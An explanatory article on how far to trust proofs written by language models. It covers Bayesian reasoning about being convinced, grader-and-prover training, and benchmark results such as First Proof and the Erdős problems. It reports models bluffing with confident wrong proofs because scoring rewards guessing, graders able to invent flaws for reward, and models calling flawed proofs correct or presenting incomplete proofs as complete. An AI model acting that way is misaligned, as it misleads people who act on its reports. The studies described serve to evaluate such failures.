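# How far to trust mathematical results and proofs from language models when you cannot check them

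## What does it mean to rely on a proof you cannot check?

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that continues a text piece by piece, following statistical patterns in a very large body of earlier writing. These models now write mathematics on request, from homework answers to proofs of statements that mathematicians had left open, including for people who cannot judge the reply. Terence Tao reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that a public online database of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. No expert has yet vouched for many of these proofs, and several of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to check them. A student who asks a model about a geometry problem, or a saver who asks it to compare two pensions, is in the same position, but no one else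 sees the answer.

Relying on a result means acting as if it were true. Whether that is sensible depends on what the model has produced and how often output of that kind is wrong.

### Theorems, proofs and one bad step

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved. One example, from The Indian Express, is that the sum of two even numbers is even. This theorem applies only under the assumption that both numbers are even. Trying 2 + 4, then 10 + 16, then a thousand more pairs makes the statement believable but leaves infinitely many pairs untried. A proof covers every pair at once. Every even number is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number and therefore even.

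A counterexample is a single case that refutes a general statement. For example, "All odd numbers are prime" holds for 3, 5 and 7 but fails for 9. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, use this statement as an example of the blunders that AI-generated mathematics can contain even when it looks flawless.

A small mistake can break this proof. Suppose the writer calls both even numbers 2a, adds them to get 4a, and concludes that the sum of two even numbers is always divisible by 4. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is false, because 2 + 4 = 6. By using one letter for both numbers, the writer has assumed they are equal, so the argument only applies to equal numbers. Each step of a proof depends on the steps it relies on being correct, so one bad step can invalidate the whole proof.

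The same thing happens in research. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them a day later. According to The Indian Express, a sign error in one manuscript had invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two depended on.

The risk of an error grows with the length of a proof. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines a model that gets 99% of its individual steps right and has to chain 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain is correct is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. In practice, people repair flawed proofs. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a significant flaw, and Wiles needed about another year to fix it. The theorem was true even while its proof was flawed, since a failed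 proof leaves its conclusion unproved but doesn't make it false. But only someone who can follow the argument can tell whether an error is repairable or fatal.

### An answer, an informal proof or a formal proof

A final answer is a result given without an argument, such as a number, a formula, a recommended move, or a "yes". It can be right even when the model has nothing resembling a proof. Klowden and Tao remark on how well models now guess the answers to very complex questions. Some answers are still easy to test. For example, anyone who can do the arithmetic can check a claimed solution to an equation by substituting it back in.

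An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, like those in textbooks and journals. It skips steps that the writer considers routine, and the reader has to judge whether they are in fact routine. Chatbots normally give informal proofs when asked to prove something.

A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program can check every step. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) defines formal proofs as computer-verifiable proofs in systems such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. People or models write proofs in these systems, called proof assistants, which check each step against axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, and results already established. Lean is the one most used with language models. Persuasive writing does not affect the check, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it says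 what the original claim was meant to say. If a chatbot writes that "Lean has verified this", somebody needs to run Lean on the proof to confirm it.

### Games and decisions

People also ask models what to do, and the reply may lean on game theory or decision theory. Four terms come up constantly.

In a **zero-sum game**, whatever one player wins the other loses, as in rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round. A **mixed strategy** is a plan that chooses among actions with stated probabilities, such as playing each shape with probability 1/3. A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, it is an equilibrium for both players to use the mixed strategy above. **Utility** is a number for how much a person cares about an outcome, and an option's **expected utility** is the average utility of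 its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An option with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 3.

Valid mathematics can still be poor advice. The equal-thirds plan for rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against every opponent, even one who plays rock every time and would lose every round to paper. Likewise, the arithmetic behind the figure of 3 is correct even if somebody made up the 30%.

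### What being convinced is worth

Someone who cannot check the steps of an informal proof can still read it and find it more or less convincing. How much should they trust that impression?

The philosophers Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, distinguish being justified in believing a theorem from having mathematical justification for it. A well-informed expert's word can justify belief without providing mathematical justification. So can certain fast tests for prime numbers, which mathematicians do not count as proofs even though they may be less likely to mislead than a long human proof. Tanswell and Berg hold that proofs from language models can never supply properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. That conclusion matters more to mathematicians than to lay readers, who could not get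 such justification from an equally difficult human proof either. Lay readers can still judge how likely the result is to be true.

How accurate a system needs to be depends on the use. Kontorovich would refuse to rely on one that got 99 of every 100 research papers right, because he wants to build further theorems on them and could not tell which one was wrong. A person making one decision of moderate importance might reasonably accept 99% accuracy, but it is hard to know whether a system comes anywhere near that.

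Bayes' rule is the standard way of working this out. It starts from the base rate, the share of results of a given kind that are correct before anyone checks them, and it needs two facts about the check. False acceptance is the check passing a wrong result. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a study that includes a test of models as proof checkers, writes its rate as P(accept | incorrect), the probability of acceptance given that the proof is incorrect. The opposite error, turning away a right result, is a false rejection. Here the "check" is simply the reader's sense of being convinced, and the rule reads:

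P(right | convincing) = P(right) × P(convincing | right) ÷ [P(right) × P(convincing | right) + P(wrong) × P(convincing | wrong)]

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of a model's proofs are right, and that a lay reader finds 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones convincing. Out of 1,000 proofs, the reader would find 665 of the 700 right ones and 240 of the 300 wrong ones convincing. Of those 905 convincing proofs, about 73% are right. Working through a whole proof and finding it convincing therefore raises the probability that it is right only from 70% to about 73%.

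A lay reader's doubt is more informative than their approval. Of the 95 proofs that fail to convince this reader, 35 are right and 60 are wrong, so the chance that such a proof is right drops to 37%. A lay reader who finds something fishy should take that seriously, though it doesn't happen very often.

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) states the rule in terms of odds, which shows why the check changed so little. The odds that a result is right after the check equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio, the pass rate for right results divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. In the example, the odds start at 7 to 3 and the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. When the ratio is close to 1, belief stays close to the base rate, however strong the feeling of conviction.

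The base rate varies with the difficulty and subject of the problem. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, the share of incorrect proofs rose with difficulty and was highest in geometry among the four main categories. If only 20% of the proofs on some hard kind of problem are right, a proof that the same reader finds just as convincing has a 23% chance of being right.

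Tanswell and Berg give another reason not to assume that a model with a good record on one kind of problem will be reliable on another. A model trained on finitely many examples could have learned a rule that matches addition on every sum so far but differs from it past some enormous total. The same worry could be raised about people, but Tanswell and Berg reply that human mathematicians share a biology, a culture and a long history of agreeing with one another, while models are known to go wrong in arbitrary places. Their argument seems stronger against certainty than against using track records at all. Still, a model's success on textbook exercises is weak evidence of how it will do on a problem unlike them.

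### Why wrong proofs convince

A false acceptance rate of 80% may seem insulting to the reader. For experts, at least, it would once have been too pessimistic, because wrong proofs used to look wrong. Klowden and Tao describe a "smell" that gives experienced mathematicians a first impression of an argument well before they check its steps. People who lacked mathematical judgement tended to write proofs with enough surface defects to arouse suspicion. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

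According to Tao, generative AI is optimised to produce output that looks satisfactory, so a proof that looks correct may or may not be. The polish can also hide which steps need the most scrutiny. In a human proof, the difficult steps tend to be visible, for example through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma (a smaller result proved on the way to the main one), and an attentive reader slows down there. A model's proof may be equally polished in the routine steps and in those where errors are more likely.

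In *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a researcher describes finding an error in a model's believable proof. The model had offered a general statement about the coefficients in a formula, with a proof that drew on fairly advanced theory. The researcher thought the statement was too good to be true, checked the proof line by line, and found that it relied on a plausible but false claim. Both suspecting the error and finding it took expertise, and a lay reader would have had only the believable proof to go on.

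### What a check does to wrong proofs

If conviction is such a weak check, which improvement would help most? The table keeps the base rate at 70% and varies the check.

| Check | Right proofs that pass | Wrong proofs that pass | Chance that a passing proof is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lay reader above | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| A reader who never doubts a right proof | 100% | 80% | 74% |
| A reader fooled by one wrong proof in ten | 95% | 10% | 96% |
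| A harsh test that fails half of all right proofs | 50% | 1% | 99% |

Making a check better at rejecting wrong proofs adds more than twenty percentage points to the probability that a proof that passes is correct, compared with one point for making it better at recognising good proofs. Even a test that rejects half of the good proofs provides strong evidence when a proof passes, as long as it rarely passes wrong ones, though many sound results then go unused. The main question about any proposed check is therefore how often it would pass a wrong proof.

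Kamitani and Shirakawa make a similar comparison for images reconstructed from brain activity. If judges ask only whether a reconstruction looks realistic, they might pass 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones, a ratio of about 1.06. If the test is instead to identify the true image among 100 candidates from the reconstruction, genuine ones might pass 90% of the time and spurious ones about 1%, a ratio of 90. If 70% of proofs were correct to begin with, a proof that passed a check with that ratio would have a more than 99% chance of being right.

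Some habits that feel like checking make a reader more likely to accept a false result. One is asking the model again until it produces a convincing proof. Every proof of a false statement is wrong, but if each attempt has an 80% chance of convincing the reader, the chance of getting at least one convincing proof is 96% in two independent attempts and more than 99% in three. Asking the model to rewrite its argument more clearly can also mislead. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that polishing adds no information about whether the underlying claim is true. A clearer version may help a reader spot the faulty step, but a reader who goes by general impression will only find it more persuasive.

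The strongest kind of check is one whose acceptance logically entails the claim, typically a machine-checkable proof. For the statement as formalised, the rate of false acceptance is then zero by construction. In practice the rate is somewhat above zero, for reasons unrelated to how persuasive the proof is to read: the formal statement may not match the intended claim, the checking program may have a bug, or the proof may depend on an unjustified axiom.

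## How does a language model arrive at a proof?

A language model writes a proof the same way it writes any other text, one token at a time. A token is a short run of characters, often a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. It then repeats the process with the longer text. Nothing in this process checks whether a line follows from the one before it, so the model can produce false steps as well as true ones. Because of the randomness, the same question can produce a sound proof on one attempt and a flawed one on the next.

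Many current models write out their working at length before they answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference this makes by asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, gave 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive a word like this in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working first, goes through the word letter by letter and reliably gets 1. The working is generated text like any other and can contain the same mistakes, but each line becomes input for the next, so the model can split a problem into steps small enough to get right.

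The workings have become very long. In 2025 OpenAI tested a new model on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the model worked for hours, while the company's earlier o1 worked for seconds. One of the model's developers told Scientific American that the extra time gave "surprising gains".

### Many attempts and a way to choose

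A language model's attempts at a problem differ, so a developer can run many and keep the best. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, Johns Hopkins mathematician Emily Riehl compares this to several students who work separately, then meet and hand in only their best solution. The developer needs a way to identify the best attempt. For proofs, this is usually a model grader, a language model that judges whether an informal proof is correct.

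*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such search. For each hard problem, the model writes 64 proofs and then 64 separate reviews of each. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the best average marks and selects eight reviews of each, preferring those that found a fault. The model then writes a revised proof from each selected review and the proof it reviewed, up to 512 in a round. The search stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 of its reviews. Human experts marked the results and credited the system with five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad.

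On a hard problem, this kind of selection depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. Suppose that one of 64 attempts is correct, and that the grader passes 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. On average it passes 0.95 correct proofs and 3.15 wrong ones, so a proof that passes has a 23% chance of being correct. A second, independent review of the proofs that passed would raise that to about 85%. But if the reviews all miss the same kind of error, a proof with only that error can pass every review.

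A critic model from another company may miss different errors. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. The pair caught three of its own false claims, including one that Koren thinks a single pass would have missed. He also ran a single pass without a critic, which produced the most finished-looking but least verified document of his three methods. The experiment shows that such a pair can catch false claims, but not how often, because it involved one problem and one operator, and Koren labels the mathematics in his draft as unverified.

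### Running code and calling a proof assistant

A model can also hand part of the work to other software. It writes a short program, and a surrounding system runs it and adds the output to the text. The model then doesn't have to predict the result of a long calculation. Code can also search thousands of cases for a counterexample.

A proof assistant gives stricter feedback. The model writes a command, called a tactic, and the assistant either rejects it or returns whatever remains to be proved. OpenAI described an early example in which its model made a statistical guess that n + 1 solved a problem and left the confirmation to a routine tactic, which involves no statistical guessing. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls AI models "fuzzy and statistical" and Lean's checker "hyper-literal".

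### Steps from memory

A language model derives some steps of a proof from earlier steps and recalls others from its training text. Mathematicians also cite known theorems without proving them again. But a theorem holds only under certain conditions, and a model can recall the conclusion without checking that those conditions are met.

On a clock face numbered 0 to 11, 12 counts as 0, 13 as 1 and so on. The numbers that equal their own square on this clock are 0, 1, 4 and 9. For example, 4 × 4 = 16, which counts as 4, and 9 × 9 = 81, which is six full turns plus 9. Squaring all twelve numbers one by one gives the full list without any recalled theorem. The school method finds only 0 and 1. It rewrites x² = x as x(x − 1) = 0 and then uses the recalled rule that a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Every line looks right, but the rule, which is true of ordinary numbers, is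 false here because 4 × 3 = 12 counts as 0 although neither 4 nor 3 does.

Riehl's Scientific American article describes a research-level version of this mistake involving idempotents, which in arithmetic are numbers that equal their own squares. Every model she had asked by 2025 assumed that the theory of idempotents works the same way for weak infinite-dimensional categories, abstract structures from her field, as for ordinary ones. Experts know that it doesn't. In her experience, the models tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that applies familiar theorems where little text records that they fail. Newer models may well avoid this particular error, but they could make the same kind of mistake on a well-known game with altered payoffs.

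Memory is also less reliable for rare statements. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts, which a model cannot infer from any pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A lemma from a single obscure paper is somewhat similar, although a model might be able to derive it. Under Shao and colleagues' marking rules, a proof that relies on a result from a paper cannot get full marks unless it also proves that result.

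### What training rewards

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts, a program scores them, and the training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what the score measures.

The simplest score compares the final answer with a known one. This works well in mathematics, where many problems have known answers. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on school problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. It attributes the fast progress since then partly to the fact that answers in mathematics are right or wrong. But a final-answer score ignores the reasoning. Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, and would earn full marks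 even though the method is invalid. Shao and colleagues write that models trained with this score still frequently produce invalid proofs and often accept wrong proofs with obvious flaws. The score also cannot be used when the task is to prove a given statement, because there is no final answer to compare.

Developers can instead reward a model according to the mark that a grader model gives its whole written proof. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and generated proofs for them. Experts marked a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small gaps or errors, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The researchers then trained the grader to predict these marks, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its mark and the expert's. The grader could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right low mark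 while inventing the flaw. To prevent this, the researchers added another model that checks whether the reported flaws exist. The average quality of the grader's reviews, as scored by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's marks stayed as accurate as before.

The proof-writing model then trains to get high marks from this grader. It earns full reward for any proof the grader accepts, so it loses no reward for errors that the grader regularly misses. In the last two rounds of training, no human marked any proofs. The system labelled a proof correct if repeated reviews found no fault that a second check confirmed. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but the system could still reward a persuasive error.

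It is much harder to get a persuasive error past a proof assistant. Koren gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained on about eighty million formal statements that software had translated from ordinary language. AlphaProof earns its reward only when Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, accepts the proof. The reward does not depend on whether the formal statement is faithful to the original or whether a person could follow the argument, which would need a separate reward.

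Lean's check also doesn't cover a prose proof that comes with the code. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but Lean checked only the code, so its result doesn't show that the proof in the paper is correct.

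Some developers combine these signals. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to grade prose proofs, using labels that come partly from Lean. A proof is labeled correct if its Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the prose steps match the formal ones. Lean checks the formal logic reliably, but a language model still judges whether the prose matches it.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

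In their plain form, none of these signals rewards a model for admitting that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why models keep producing confident falsehoods. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular evaluations that the paper examines are graded this way. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are in effect training them to guess when they are unsure.

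The arithmetic is hard to dispute. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives that test scoring makes the bluffing persist, but they did not test this by training models under different scoring rules. They reprint a suggestive graph from OpenAI, which shows that before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were right. They note that this training can weaken the match.

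Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then has the expected score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so the expected score is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, although the paper prints 2. A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it does better to say "I don't know".

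| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained with a reward that has a similar effect. Shao and colleagues found that when the model wrote and assessed a proof in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore gave the proof a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the self-assessment 0.24. A wrong proof that the model calls correct scores 0. The same proof scores 0.24 if the model accurately describes its flaws, and a correct proof scores 1 if the model recognises that it is correct.

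Suppose the grader is accurate and the proof is either fully right, with probability p, or worthless. Under this reward scheme, calling the proof correct earns p on average, and calling it worthless earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p). Calling it correct therefore earns more only when p is above one half. That is better than rewarding every bluff, but someone about to act on a proof would usually want much more than even odds.

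### The laboratory's system and the user's product

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets a single reply that nobody has screened. The results that make the news are often produced very differently. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an unreleased model running as about 10,000 agents, copies that worked at the same time and exchanged messages. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, passed useful ideas between groups, and moved agents over from other problems when this one began to look promising. The agents took 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours for the Lean proof.

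Quanta Magazine also reports that the public had no access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents used across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

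Most of the results OpenAI released in October took far less effort. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's statement that almost all of the 372 came from a single agent and a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing use at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the public can buy. However, the model was again unreleased, and the results were selected in another way. Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it published roughly one result for every eleven problems tried. This is not a success rate, because some of the unpublished results may have been correct but uninteresting. Still, a user who brings one problem to a model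 should compare it with the 4,000 problems tried, not the 372 results published.

Announcements often leave out the number of failures. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI announced ten results from an early version of Astra, at under $2,000 each, but did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

Human judgement can also be part of the system. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. Even so, OpenAI at first believed its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but later concluded it was wrong.

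Access to the strongest models is still limited. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised $5 million to a fund that will give some researchers access, but Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) quotes a mathematician who says that no institution in Romania, or in most other countries, can apply. Parts of the method are easier to get. DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 openly, and Koren's prover and critic were two commercial models. His setup also needed a person who understood the mathematics to separate the critic's sound objections from its mistaken ones.

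## How often are the proofs correct?

Since early 2025, experts have graded model-written proofs in several controlled tests. The share of a system's proofs they accepted ranged from none to nine in ten. The tests used different models, problems and amounts of computing per attempt, so a success rate means little without those details.

### Competition problems

Mathematical olympiads ask for complete proofs, which markers usually score out of 7. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested several leading models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, and experts marked the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far more than the others but still below 30%, and most of the models scored below 5%.

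At the time, the best models matched top human competitors on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where each answer is a whole number and only the answer is scored. The AIME is also easier, since it is the qualifying round for the Olympiad, so answer-only scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who had seen only the AIME results would have badly overestimated how often the models' proofs were correct. In the Open Proof Corpus, from the same year, the share of incorrect proofs also rose as the problems got harder.

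The laboratories' own systems did far better than publicly available models, which scored below 40%, on the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Former medallists graded its proofs, so the result is OpenAI's claim rather than the IMO's. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, and its result was officially certified.

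Part of the difference between a laboratory's system and a single reply comes from selecting among several proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced a set of 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Experts marked each solution from 0 to 7. When a model grader picked one proof out of 16, the average mark of the chosen proof ranged from 2.48 to 4.14, depending on the grader. A better grader can therefore raise the score considerably without improving the model that writes the proofs.

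Developers outside the largest laboratories have since claimed gold too. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) is the developers' own account of a system built on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of openly released models. Like DeepSeekMath-V2, the system writes many proofs and reviews them repeatedly to choose one. If no proof passes after eight rounds, it submits the highest-ranked one. In the developers' experiments on 30 problems, a jury of three other companies' models decided which proofs deserved full credit. This is weaker evidence than human marking, since the jury may miss some of the same errors as the system.

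The MathArena project keeps testing new models on recent competitions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* describes checking the final answer where a problem has one and, where it doesn't, having judges mark the written proof criterion by criterion. A high MathArena score is evidence about proofs only if it comes from a contest where judges marked the proofs.

### Unpublished research problems

Olympiad problems have short solutions and resemble earlier olympiad problems, which models have seen in large numbers. First Proof was an attempt to test models on research questions whose answers they could not have seen. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems whose solutions they had not published and gave everyone a week to solve them. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the mathematicians' own trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini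 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

The entrants did better collectively, solving at least six of the ten problems by the Harvard Mathematics Department's count. But the round had no formal grading, some proofs were nearly impossible to vet, and it was not always clear how much people had helped the models. OpenAI's own count of likely correct proofs moved between five and six because of the problem it later stopped claiming to have solved.

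The organisers ran the June 2026 round themselves, and *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues) describes it in full. Research mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own work, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Before the test they tried the problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the final ten. Four systems then had 24 hours without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem. Three academic teams entered the others, which were harnesses (programs that call public models many times and combine the results).

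Thirty experts refereed the answers. Two or three reviewed each answer, without being told which system had written it. Nature calls this the first test to combine research-level problems, material absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. First Proof has accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic but does not use company money to pay its editorial board.

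The counts below come from the verdicts in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). An answer passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without another review.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
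|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 answers, 17 (44%) passed. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because a technical failure left it without an answer to the sixth problem. The organisers think it would probably have passed, which may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as six or seven. The Princeton team reported that timeouts had corrupted its run, so its one passing answer probably understates what the system can do.

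A pass did not always mean a complete solution either. The third problem was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and ProofCouncil settled the question for only some of them. The referees still passed its answer because the mathematics was correct and new, and the contributors did not have a complete answer themselves.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's result is the most relevant to someone who types a question into a chatbot. It passed on five of ten problems at about $12 each. The UCLA harness used the same model and also passed on five, but cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil also cost more, but it solved a problem on stochastic equations that none of the other systems solved.

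Four of the nineteen rejected answers included an explicit statement that they were incomplete. A fifth began with such a statement but then presented its argument as a full proof. The editors mention no such statement in any of ChatGPT's five failures. One of those was presented as a complete proof but contained an error that the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find. The prompt may have contributed, since it included an instruction not to return until the model had a complete proof.

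For the October 2026 round, the organisers changed the scoring so that giving no answer scored better than giving a wrong one. To pass, an answer needed an average correctness score of at least 0.5 from its referees, on a scale from −1 to 1. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed on nine of the ten problems and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, passed on seven. Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports four passes for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize, the first entrant built on a model that anyone can download.

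Siege's three passes came from only five answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined the other five problems and scored zero on each. Three out of five isn't obviously worse than Astra's seven out of ten, especially for a user who would rather have no proof than a wrong one.

A more elaborate system does not guarantee better results. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Astra among MerLean's base models, yet MerLean passed on three fewer problems than Astra did alone. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five problems in June and Astra passed on seven in October, which suggests progress. But *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking had changed.

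### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains the online database of Erdős's problems, which has become a popular testing ground for language models. In a well-known false alarm, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

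*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) later stated accurately that the model had found published solutions to the ten problems. Finding them was useful, because mathematicians had wasted effort on questions that somebody had already answered. But people wrote those solutions, so they don't show how often GPT-5 can write a correct proof.

Two months later, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a much more careful exercise. Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave a research system built on Gemini Deep Think all 700 problems that the database then listed as open. The system reviewed its own output and passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then went through these answers, discarding the clearly wrong ones before specialists examined the rest. They judged 12 too ambiguous to mark. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*,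 give the results for the other 200:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean to ask | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers were wrong, even though all of them had passed the system's own review. The first-round markers worked quickly and were mostly not specialists in the relevant area, so a few of these verdicts may be mistaken, but hardly enough to change the conclusion that most of the answers were wrong.

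The 50 answers in the middle row were mathematically valid, but the system had read the problem in a way that missed its point and often made the solution trivial. Sometimes the database or Erdős himself had misstated the problem. More often, a technical term had two legitimate meanings and the system chose the wrong one.

Only five of the 13 successes appear to be new results. Three of those five answered only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none of the five substantial enough for a research paper on its own. For another five successes, the system had found a solution in the literature, and for the remaining three, it had worked out a solution that the team later found in print. The count of new results was once nine. Feng and colleagues write that searching the literature took them longer than checking the mathematics.

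A company ran this study on its own system, but it was unusually candid about the results. On Terence Tao's advice, the team prominently featured both the failures and the successes. A press release about only the five solved Erdős problems would also have been accurate, but it would have given readers a very different impression.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 are by far the largest body of model-written research mathematics, but nobody has checked the whole set for correctness. They fall into 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

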